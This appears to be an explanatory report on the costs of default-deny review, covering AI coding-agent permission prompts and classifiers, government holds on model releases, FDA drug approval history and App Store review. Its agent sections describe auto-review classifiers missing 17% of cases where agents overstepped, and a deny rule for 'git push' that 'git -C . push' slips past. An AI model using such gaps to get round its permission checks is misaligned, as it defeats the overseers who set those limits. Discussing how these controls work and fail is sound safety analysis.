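# What default-deny review of AI capabilities costs, and who pays

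## What is default-deny review, and what can it cost?

Default-deny review means refusing every request until a reviewer approves it. Drug regulators and security engineers have worked this way for decades, and the practice now governs much of what AI systems may do. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. For example, when it needs to run a project's tests in Manual mode, it holds the command, `npm test`, and shows a prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the line "This command requires approval" and four options: yes, yes and don't ask again, yes and switch to an automatic mode, or no. The session waits until someone picks one, so the tests may not run until the programmer gets back from lunch.

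Running tests is routine for programmers, but it also runs whatever code the test files contain, so a cautious designer has some reason to want a person to look first. One such wait hardly matters, but agents take many actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 reached outside the agent's permitted workspace, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Such actions are often mundane network calls or simple scripts.

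The rule behind the prompt is default-deny, under which a request fails unless a reviewer approves it. Under the opposite rule, default-allow, a request goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it. Both can involve reviewers, but they differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't answer. Codex can send its approval requests to a second program instead of the user, and according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the action does not run if that program times out or fails. Claude Code likewise denies an action when Anthropic's server returns no verdict on it. Under default-allow, both actions would go ahead. Default-deny therefore limits how much can happen to what the gatekeeper (the agency, company, team or program whose approval counts) gets around to approving, because any request it never reviews stays forbidden.

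Security standards name the two rules by their exceptions, so default-deny is called "allow by exception". CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces the US federal control of that name, which blocks all network traffic at a boundary except connections that are essential and approved. Default-allow is called "deny by exception", which CodePath lists as the federal name for a control on unauthorised software.

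### Three levels of gate

Gatekeepers apply the rule to AI at three levels: the release of a model, the distribution of apps and tools, and the single action an agent is about to take.

Model release is the newest of these. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.6, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), to everyone, but at the US government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The executive order of 2 June that set up the government's framework for such models disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. But on 12 June the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had then disabled both entirely, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI acted as if the rule for releasing a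 model were default-deny, although it was formally default-allow.

Apple has a long-standing, explicit rule that it reviews every app, whether a game or an AI assistant, before it reaches the App Store. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions reviewed and 2,093,244 rejected, about 23%. The same app may be counted several times, since a developer can resubmit it until it passes.

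The `npm test` prompt is an example of default-deny review of a single action, though the reviewer for such actions has been changing. In recent versions of Claude Code, an interactive session starts in auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, checks actions in place of the user. Some actions, such as edits to files in the project, skip the check. Actions that go to the classifier still don't run without approval.

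### Two errors, and a confusion of names

A gatekeeper can err by refusing something that would have been safe and useful (a false denial) or by permitting something that turns out to be harmful or, in the case of a medicine, useless (a false approval).

Most of the literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives, but different fields use the terms in opposite senses. Chaudhuri and Lo, writing about the approval of medical products, use "false positive" for approving an ineffective therapy with potentially dangerous side effects. A drug trial tests whether the drug works, so a positive result is good news. In security, where filters check for attacks, a positive result is bad news. The glossary entry *False Positive* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the definition "Incorrectly classifying benign activity as malicious."

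This confusion can seriously distort a comparison. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an early version of the classifier a false positive rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic and a false negative rate of 17% on a small set of real cases where the agent had overstepped. In the security sense, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. A drug statistician could take the same figures to mean that it blocked 17% of harmless actions and let through 0.4% of dangerous ones, and would think it both much safer and much more obstructive than it was. The rest of this report uses "false denial" and "false approval" because they mean the same thing in both fields.

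Making one of the two errors less likely also makes the other more likely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), its guidance on trials that judge a drug by more than one outcome, or endpoint. The usual standard in the guidance limits the chance of a false favourable conclusion to 2.5%. If a trial has two independent endpoints and success on either one counts, a useless drug passes with probability 1 − (0.975 × 0.975), or about 5%, twice the intended rate. If the drug must succeed on both, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a working drug's effect on each, the drug passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and fails 36% of the time.

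The FDA's remedy is a larger trial with about a 90% chance of detecting an effect on each endpoint, which brings the joint chance back to roughly 80%. A stricter test therefore either rejects some working drugs or needs more patients, which takes money and time. A better reviewer or more evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once, but someone has to pay for it.

### Five kinds of cost

False denials are only part of the bill. A gatekeeper who never made an error would still keep safe requests waiting, and would still have to read them. The costs fall into five kinds:

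- Delay. OpenAI gave selected partners GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, and the news site Axios reported the government's clearance for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later.
- Outright loss. When a programmer starts Claude Code from a script, nobody is there to answer prompts, so by default the program denies any call that needs an approval the programmer did not arrange beforehand, and that piece of work may simply not get done.
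- Projects that people never start, or take elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues write that approval waits often make long background sessions impossible, and a user who knows this has little reason to begin one.
- The labour of applying and reviewing. By the account in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts demand dozens or hundreds of security decisions from developers every day.
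- Harm through workarounds, meaning routes to the forbidden thing that the gatekeeper does not review. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set it to allow every command beginning with the word "python", and a Python command can do almost anything.

Labour and workarounds are much easier to observe than delay, outright loss and deterred projects, because they leave traces. Anthropic, for example, could count permission prompts and inspect how people had configured the product, and found that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

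Dates give the length of a delay but not its cost. The cost of GPT-5.6's twelve-day delay depends on what people would have done with the model in that time, including any harm they would have done, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the launch had gone ahead in June as planned.

Outright loss is worse, because whatever was refused never gets used, so there is no evidence to show that the refusal was wrong. A wrong approval usually comes to light eventually, through a deleted database or a patient with a damaged liver. Apple approved 387,087 submissions in 2025 after first rejecting them, so those losses were not final. The other 1.7 million rejections are a mix of scams, broken apps, early attempts at apps that passed later, and presumably some decent apps whose developers gave up. The total does not separate these groups, and even Apple would have to guess the size of the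 last one.

A deterred project leaves no record. The nine million submissions don't include apps that developers never wrote because they expected a rejection, or apps that they took to another platform. To estimate these, a researcher needs evidence from outside the gatekeeper's files, such as a comparison with a country or period in which review was looser, or a survey of people who might have applied.

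This lopsided evidence probably affects gatekeepers as well as researchers. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA puts far too much weight on errors of commission (approving a bad drug) relative to errors of omission (holding back a good one), and that its wish to avoid blame makes the bias worse. Their account is critical and covers only one agency, but the mechanism they describe requires little more than that the victims of a wrong approval are visible while those of a wrong refusal can't be identified. Many other gatekeepers are in the same position.

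### The case for denying by default

The classic argument for denying by default, despite its drawbacks, comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out eight design principles for computers that several people share. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue partly that the designers of a large system will not think properly about every object, and that it is safer to deny access to the ones they neglect.

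Designers make mistakes under either rule, but the mistakes are easier to notice when a system grants permission explicitly. In that kind of system, a mistake tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and people notice quickly. In a system that lists prohibitions, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should not have access, and it may go unnoticed because people don't test for that in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder treat all eight of their principles, including this one, as warnings rather than laws, and say that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

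Claude Code's permission rules show the asymmetry. A user can write a rule that allows every command starting with `npm`. If the agent produces a slightly malformed version, `npm test &&`, the rule does not cover it, and in Manual mode the user sees an unnecessary prompt, which is a nuisance. A user can also write a rule that forbids every command starting with `git push`, which sends code to a shared server. Anthropic warns that this rule does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Unless another check stops it, the code is sent, and the user may go on believing that the rule works.

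Auto mode combines elements of default-deny and default-allow. If its classifier fails to answer, it denies the action, which is the safe outcome. But the classifier's criteria, set by Anthropic, are largely a list of things to block, with more than twenty rules by default, along with instructions for judging what the user has authorised. A dangerous action that resembles nothing on the list is more likely to be allowed, and that failure is easy to miss.

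Saltzer and Schroeder call a mistaken refusal "a safe situation" because someone will detect it quickly. They did not spell out that this helps only if the person refused access knows they should have it, can complain, and has the complaint considered. That was a fair assumption on a shared computer in 1975, since users generally knew which files they were entitled to and could go and find whoever ran the machine. A later definition in the NIST glossary makes some provision for such complaints by pairing "default deny all" with a clear and timely process for adding exceptions.

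How far the condition holds for AI depends on the level. A programmer using Claude Code interactively is fairly well placed, because they can see recently blocked actions, approve them for another try, and use a command to report mistaken blocks. App developers can revise and resubmit a rejected app. They can also appeal when Apple removes an app that is already in the store. In 2025 Apple counted 26,305 such appeals and 423 restorations, or 1.6%. Apple says most of the removals under appeal involved illegality or fraud. That may well be correct, but an office that gave appeals little consideration would produce much the same percentage. The people who would have used a missing app are not told it was refused, so they don't know there is anything to complain about.

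When the review applies to a model's release, the company at least knows what has happened. Anthropic objected publicly to the June directive on the day it received it. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the company had to guess what it had to rebut.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that the owner of a file system can look up whether a user may read a file, while a review has to find out whether a new drug or model is safe to release. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about mistakes in a mechanism, where the system does something its owner did not intend. In a review, a complaint from the applicant is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong, because applicants with dangerous products complain too.

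## What did slower drug approval cost?

Drug regulation has one of the longest records of default-deny review, and the American record is unusually informative because the country changed its default partway through. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA then had sixty days to reject the application, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, citing the statute in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, call this automatic approval. Seidman adds in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the law limited the grounds for rejection. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 effectively repealed this default-allow rule, and since then a new drug has stayed off the market until the FDA approves it.

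Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused deformities in several thousand European babies. Under the old rule, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept the drug out of American pharmacies by blocking its application because she judged the testing inadequate. But manufacturers could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide that way, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who took it early in pregnancy. Seidman attributes the American escape to luck as well as to Kelsey's courage.

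Besides reversing the default, the amendments required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get the FDA's agreement before testing it on people. They also gave the FDA power over advertising claims. Because these changes came together, the studies below estimate their combined effect, and nobody has isolated the effect of reversing the default.

The work of applying is the easiest burden to see. Seidman reproduces page counts for applications from the drug company Parke-Davis. Its application for an epinephrine preparation in 1938 had 27 pages, one for an expectorant in 1948 had 73, and one for another drug in 1958 had 430. The application for the contraceptive Norlestrin in 1962 had 12,370 pages, and the one for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968 had about 72,000, in 167 volumes. Applications were already growing quickly under the old rule, but the later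 growth was much faster.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the best-known estimate of the amendments' cost. He counted new chemical entities, which are compounds that no company had previously marketed, and excluded new dosages and combinations of old drugs. Henninger's *Drug Lag* reports that Peltzman found an average of 43 effective new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and 16 a year in the decade after.

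The number of new drugs could have fallen after 1962 for other reasons, so Peltzman estimated how many would have appeared without the amendments. He assumed that companies develop drugs in response to demand, with a delay. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from variables such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He then used later values of those variables to predict the number of new drugs after 1962, and subtracted the number that actually appeared. He attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

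Peltzman found little evidence that the missing drugs were useless ones, whose absence would be a benefit. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug would drop as doctors learned the truth. But demand four years after launch differed little from demand shortly after launch, both before 1962 and after. Hospitals, state drug panels and an American Medical Association council also rated fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective in either period.

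According to Seidman's summary, consumers gained about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year from the smaller flow of new drugs and information, and about $50 million more from weaker competition. The net loss was therefore roughly $250–350 million a year.

At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected to using sales as a measure of medical worth. He cited a drug that doctors often prescribed, though most experts thought they should hardly use it. The objection has some merit, since a patient can't easily tell whether a pill worked, and a doctor who sees a few dozen cases may not be able to either. It applies less to the expert ratings, which don't depend on sales.

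Nelson also demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the US. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs but declined to argue their merits, saying that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson told Peltzman that his case failed without a list, although nobody could have listed the drugs that were never developed.

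The FDA testified at those hearings that Americans were not missing any significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that this is close to a tautology, because a drug counts as known to be safe and effective when the FDA judges the evidence sufficient. By that standard, a gatekeeper can hardly ever wrongly deny approval.

### Other reasons for the decline

The more serious problem with Peltzman's estimate is that the shortfall includes the effects of everything that changed after 1962 and was not in his equation. Grabowski and colleagues describe several possible causes. An FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, argued that chemists had already made the easier discoveries in the 1940s and 1950s, and that new drug introductions were also falling in England, France and Germany. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies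 away from new drugs, and would have done so even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Toxicology had also become more elaborate, and companies might have adopted the costlier tests anyway to avoid lawsuits.

The FDA also maintained that only the number of minor new drugs had fallen, but most academic lists of important drugs show a fall too. So do sales, which Grabowski and colleagues use as a rough check. New chemical entities introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for those introduced between 1967 and 1971. If only minor drugs had disappeared, the share should have fallen much less.

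The explanation that research opportunities were running out is harder to test, because nobody can count the discoveries that remain. Another economist, Martin Baily, used the number of drugs introduced in earlier years as a proxy, assuming that each one left fewer to find. Using data to 1969, he found that both regulation and depletion had an effect. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the depletion effect almost disappeared.

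They therefore used Britain as a comparison. British chemists worked from the same scientific knowledge, and thalidomide had injured British children, but British regulation tightened more gently. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 and did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They counted the new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, in 1963 prices, with a five-year lag between spending and launch.

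| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had a parallel in Britain, which Peltzman's method could not have revealed. The last row is also suggestive, because British productivity fell by more than half after Britain tightened its own law in 1971, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

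To estimate the amendments' effect, they assumed that American productivity would otherwise have declined after 1960 at the British rate, about 15% a year. They then added a variable equal to 0 up to 1961 and 1 from 1962 onwards, and fitted the equation to the logarithm of productivity. The coefficient on that variable was −0.85, which means the amendments multiplied the average research cost of a new drug by about 2.3 (e^0.85).

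Another version replaced the on-off variable with the FDA's average approval time, which rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. That version gave a factor of 1.86. Across all versions, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3, or a little over a third of the total rise in cost per drug.

This estimate may be too low. British companies also sold in America, so the American rules raised their costs too, and the method counts any such effect as unrelated to regulation. It does the same with the effects of Britain's own 1963 reform. On the other hand, the British data include only two years from before 1962, too few to estimate a trend reliably. The evidence seems to support a rough doubling of the cost of a new drug, but not Peltzman's attribution of the whole decline to the law.

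### How long did important drugs wait?

The studies of productivity are about drugs that companies never developed. Other research looks at drugs that arrived late, and its main early figure was William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester. He tabulated the drugs introduced in the US and Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that the US lagged considerably. Because having more drugs is not necessarily better, he also reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. He found that British doctors considered the drugs important, while American doctors had generally not heard of them.

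Wardell concluded that Britain had suffered little extra harm from side effects and that the US had lost more than it gained. One of his examples was nitrazepam, a sleeping drug that reached America in 1971, five years after it reached Britain. He estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives and sleeping drugs during those five years.

Later studies found long gaps too. Henninger cites Tufts University researchers who found that, of 46 drugs approved in the US in 1985 and 1986, 72% had been available abroad, on average 5.5 years earlier.

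The late US approval of beta blockers, one of the most quoted losses, must have led to fewer deaths than a simple multiplication suggests. Henninger writes that these drugs, which reduce the risk of death after a heart attack, were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the US until 1976, and that they save at least ten thousand lives a year. Multiplying that figure by the nine-year gap gives some 90,000 deaths. But Seidman records that one beta blocker, propranolol, was already on sale in the US at the time of the 1973 hearings. American doctors lacked some of the drugs in the class, and approval for some uses.

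Part of the lag in heart drugs also came from a single FDA official. Agency staff told Seidman that this official had the power to block the drugs, distrusted the companies and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Under the same statute, its managers began removing the bottlenecks in 1970, and by 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly. A default-deny rule lets one obstructive or overworked reviewer cause long delays, and better management can reduce some of the delay without changing the rule.

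Averages can also hide differences between drugs. In *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?*, Dranove and Meltzer (1994) measured the time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to its approval by the FDA. The average had risen from 3.5 to 13.5 years since the amendments, though this includes the company's own development work as well as FDA review. They found that more important drugs moved through both development and approval faster.

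Suppose one of ten drugs provides 90% of their combined benefit and is delayed by one year, while the other nine are delayed by six years each. The average delay is 5.5 years, but weighted by benefit it is 1.5 years (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6). Multiplying the total benefit by the unweighted average would overstate the loss more than threefold. Dranove and Meltzer conclude that earlier work probably overstated the losses from delay, although their finding doesn't cover drugs that were never submitted for approval.

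### Faster review, and Vioxx

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay the FDA fees, and in exchange the FDA commits to deciding most new applications within six to ten months. If it misses the target, the drug stays off the market, so the reform sped up reviews but left the 1962 default in place.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs gave patients and companies a combined economic benefit of $18–31 billion, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It compared this with the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the first two user-fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. Its extreme upper bound for that harm was about 56,000 life-years. Even if faster review caused all of it, the gain was at least three times the loss.

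One of the drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck launched in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson's team put its death toll at 1,349, the number of deaths in reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. The reports are voluntary, and the FDA warns against using them to work out how often a side effect occurs.

Epidemiologists had instead compared heart attacks among Californian patients who took Vioxx with those among patients on similar painkillers, and scaled up the difference using the number of American prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra heart attacks that needed hospital treatment. If 44% of them were fatal, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people.

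A recalculation in 2024 put those deaths into the earlier framework. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, which is the figure Philipson's team had used, Vioxx alone cost between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years. In money this was $32–232 billion, against a benefit that the journal version of the original study had put at $14–31 billion. The gain became a loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion. (Both ends of that range use the highest estimate of the benefit. With the lowest, the loss could reach $218 billion.)

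Whether the reform gained or lost life-years overall depends on the number of deaths. If it gained between 180,000 and 310,000 life-years, and each death lost 16.2, then between 11,000 and 19,000 deaths would cancel the gain. The reported count is far below that range and the epidemiological count is far above it. Reviews of reporting systems like the FDA's have found that 94% of adverse events go unreported for some types of drug. If that held for Vioxx, the 1,349 reported deaths would represent about 22,000 actual deaths, enough to reverse the result. The epidemiological figures do depend on a model and its assumptions, as an FDA official said in dismissing them, but relying on the reported count means assuming that nearly every death was reported.

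This doesn't show that the user fees did more harm than good. The original comparison used an upper bound for the harm, attributing every death from every withdrawn drug to faster review. That was cautious while the bound was below the gain, but a bound above the gain doesn't show whether the actual harm exceeded the gain. The FDA might well have approved Vioxx under the slower system too, and nobody knows what share of the Vioxx deaths was due to faster review. On the smallest estimate of the gain, and leaving out the other withdrawn drugs, the reform still did more good than harm if that share was below about 29% on the lower death count, or 18% on the higher one.

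The dispute does establish how much can depend on one decision. A researcher who studied a few years of approvals without a drug like Vioxx would find a clear benefit from speed, but might find the opposite after adding one such widely used drug. A long run of good approvals is therefore weak evidence that the next few years will be harmless.

Large, rare events can also favor faster approval. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. He also argues that an analysis of the FDA is incomplete if it ignores the unproven treatments people use while they wait. A balanced history of drug approval has to count both the harm from Vioxx and the benefits of approving the vaccines quickly.

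### A different threshold for each disease

All these studies are about whether the FDA as a whole has been too slow or too strict. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, argue that the answer depends on the disease. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer has much less to lose than someone with mild anaemia from trying a drug that has side effects and turns out not to work.

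Their method is to put a cost on each outcome and choose the trial that makes the expected cost as small as possible. Costs here are losses of health, not money. Let N be the number of people with the disease and n the number of patients in each arm of the trial. Let c₁ be the harm per person from a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm per person from going without a drug that works. The authors assume that the drug has an even chance of working. The expected cost is then:

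½ × [N·c₁ × P(false approval) + n·c₁] + ½ × [N·c₂ × P(false denial) + γ·n·N·c₂]

The first bracket covers a useless drug. Approving it harms everyone with the disease, and testing it harms the n patients who receive it in the trial. The second covers a drug that works. Rejecting it and waiting for the trial to finish both harm everyone with the disease. The constant γ, set at 0.00004, is the share of the full loss that each additional patient per arm adds through delay. The calculation therefore directly includes the harm from waiting for review, which the usual design does not.

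For c₂ they use a measure of severity from American data on the burden of disease. They add the year's deaths from the disease to the years people lived with disability because of it, weighting disability from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), then divide the total by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and diabetes 0.05. For c₁ they apply the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment and get 0.07, which they use for every drug.

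The regulator approves if the trial result, measured in standard errors, exceeds a cut-off λ. For a trial of a given size, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

λ = m/2 + ln(c₁/c₂)/m

where m is the result to expect, on average, from a drug that works. A trial for pancreatic cancer with 1,027 patients per arm has m ≈ 2.83. The ratio c₁/c₂ is about 0.1 and its logarithm about −2.3, so λ ≈ 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.6. The paper's more exact value is 0.587, and a useless drug will exceed that by chance 27.9% of the time. The customary limit of 2.5% corresponds to a cut-off of 1.96.

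Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for 25 leading causes of death, five of which appear here. The false denial rates are calculated from their figures for the trials' power, which is the chance that a working drug passes.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Tolerated false approvals | Resulting false denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
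| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The customary 2.5% threshold is too lenient for diabetes and prostate cancer, partly because these diseases are milder on this measure and partly because of the size of the trials. A trial with 2,400 patients per arm can use a stricter threshold and still miss very few effective drugs. The conventional design aims for 80% power, so it misses one effective drug in five, which the last column suggests is too many for every disease in the table.

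The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer instead of single values. The conclusions are the same.

The thresholds are sensitive to the base rate, which the paper assumes is one half for lack of better information about a typical drug. If only one candidate in ten works, the ratio c₁/c₂ in the formula must be multiplied by nine. For a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size, the tolerated rate of false approvals then drops from 27.9% to between 8% and 9%, which is still well above 2.5%.

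The model contains only two kinds of drug, those that work and those that are useless and have side effects, a limitation that matters more after Vioxx. Approving a drug that works carries no penalty in the model. Vioxx relieved arthritis pain, so its approval would count as correct. The model's figure for harm per patient is also an average over medical treatment in general, so it can't represent a small chance of an exceptionally dangerous product. The method is a good way to decide how much proof of benefit to demand, but it offers little guidance on how long to look for rare harms.

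### What would faster approval be worth now?

Tomas Philipson, who led the user-fee study, has since produced a far larger figure for the whole system. *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation* (Philipson 2026) estimates that cutting one year from the roughly ten that a product takes to get through development and approval would be worth about $10 trillion, and that cutting up to six years would be worth as much as $49 trillion. In *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026), Unleash Prosperity, where Philipson is a senior fellow, presents the new study as part of its campaign for faster approval.

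The estimate is based on American net sales of drugs, biological medicines and devices, which were about $676 billion in 2024. Philipson takes the value of these products to consumers to be about 15 times their price. Multiplying the two gives $10.1 trillion for one year's benefit from all such products on the market.

Most of the uncertainty is in the multiple of 15. With a multiple of 5, the same year would be worth $3.4 trillion. An average multiple also suits the first effective treatment for a disease better than the sixth, because patients waiting for the sixth can take one of the other five. Dranove and Meltzer's result suggests that most of the delay falls on less important products. The calculation doesn't subtract anything for useless or harmful products that a shorter trial would let through. The Daily Signal's *The Trump Administration’s Best Healthcare Idea Isn’t the One Getting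 Attention* (2026) reports a range of $4–61 trillion for the same study. With a range that wide, the safest conclusion is that the value of a year is very large.

Philipson's proposals focus on proof of effectiveness because, as he told Fox Business in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, that step takes up most of the time. He observes that the FDA can take up to a decade to establish that a drug works for one use, then leaves doctors to judge whether it works for others. In effect, a drug faces default-deny for its first use and something close to default-allow for later ones. This shows that the stricter rule isn't the only workable one, although doctors who prescribe a drug for a new use already have the safety evidence from the old one.

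### AI medical devices in Europe and the US

The drug lag argument, as now applied to medical AI, compares the US with Europe. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, a RealClearHealth opinion article by Dreyer and Hillis, two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, states that 97% of AI devices in ophthalmology were available in the European Union and only 8% in the US. It adds that the FDA had authorised just one of 26 AI products for digital pathology on sale in Europe and Britain. It also cites chest X-ray software from Harrison.ai, which can identify 124 findings abroad and has permission for five in the US. Dreyer and Hillis disclose ties to the company through board service and joint research. The FDA had recently rejected Harrison.ai's petition for an easier route to approval.

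The ophthalmology figures come from *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device for ophthalmic image analysis* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025), which found 36 AI products for analysing eye images that had been approved in the EU, Australia or the US. The EU had approved 35, Australia eight and the US three. The percentages are correct, but they are shares of only 36 products, almost all of them approved in the EU. They don't show how many products the FDA refused, or how many companies never applied.

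The evidence behind the 36 products is uneven. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence of performance, and eight had only one study. Ong and colleagues found 131 studies in all, but the software affected patients' care in only 11, and one of those was a randomised trial. The 11 studies covered seven products, including at least two of the three approved in the US. So at most five of the 33 products not approved in the US have any study of what happened when clinicians used them on patients.

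Some of the five have a respectable record. National programmes in Scotland and Portugal have each used one of them for over a decade to screen for diabetic eye disease. But for most of the extra European products, nobody has published evidence that they help patients. Some may still help, since companies don't always publish their results, and a product can be useful before anyone has run a good trial.

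The pathology figure has a similar history. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) identified 26 products with European or British approval, one of which the FDA had also approved. Manufacturers had self-certified 24 of the 26, meaning that they declared their own products met the requirements and no outside body reviewed the evidence. Eleven of the 26 had a peer-reviewed study on data from an institution other than the one that supplied the training data. For these products, the European figure mostly measures what companies chose to sell. Newer European rules, now phasing in, will require outside review for much of this software, which should eventually make the comparison fairer.

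The gap also varies widely by field. According to *Computational pathology in cancer diagnosis, prognosis, and prediction*, the FDA had approved nearly 400 AI devices in radiology by April 2023 and fewer than ten in pathology. The FDA would not have produced that pattern if it were blocking medical AI in general. Ong and colleagues suspect that payment matters at least as much as approval in ophthalmology, because American companies have to persuade Medicare, the public insurer for older people, to cover their products. They note that a faster FDA route for promising devices doesn't seem to have closed the gap.

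Products that did reach both markets were nevertheless delayed in the US. LumineticsCore and EyeArt both detect diabetic eye disease. LumineticsCore was approved in Europe in 2013 and reached the US in 2018, while EyeArt was approved in Europe in 2015 and in the US in 2020. Each took about five years longer to reach American patients, some of whom presumably lost sight that earlier screening would have saved. In return, the US got better evidence. All three of its approved products went through prospective trials at several centres, while several of the European approvals relied on existing data. LumineticsCore was also tested in a randomised trial, which found that patients screened with it were more likely to attend their follow-up appointments.

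## What do app store rejections cost developers and users?

Apple's reviewers decide millions of times a year whether an app, such as a new calculator or the latest version of a banking app, may enter the App Store. Each decision takes minutes and matters much less than the FDA's decision on a new drug, which takes months.

A developer uploads the app or update to App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers. Apple's software inspects the code, runs the app to look for violations, and compares it with existing apps to catch copies. A person then tries it on Apple devices. 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts* reports, based on Apple's evidence at a 2021 trial, that over 500 reviewers handle about 100,000 apps a week. That is roughly 200 apps per reviewer, or 12 minutes per app in a forty-hour week.

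The reviewer applies Apple's App Review Guidelines, which cover safety, performance, business, design and legal matters. If the app breaks a guideline, Apple rejects it and explains how. According to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, the developer can then dispute the rejection in writing, or change the app and resubmit it. If the problem is only in the store listing, the developer can correct the listing and resubmit the same build. A developer who thinks the reviewer misunderstood the app or was unfair can appeal, and one who objects to the guideline itself can suggest a change to it. Meanwhile, the new version stays out of the store, though an older approved version usually remains available.

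### What Apple's figures can't show

Apple has published yearly App Store figures since 2023 because it agreed to do so when it settled a class action by developers (MacRumors, *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data*, 2025). The 2024 column below comes from Miller's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* and heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. The 2019 figures are from the trial.

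| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 4,808,685 | 7,771,599 | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 1,747,278 | 1,931,400 | 2,093,244 |
| Share rejected | 36% | 25% | 23% |
| Approved after a rejection | not given | 295,109 | 387,087 |
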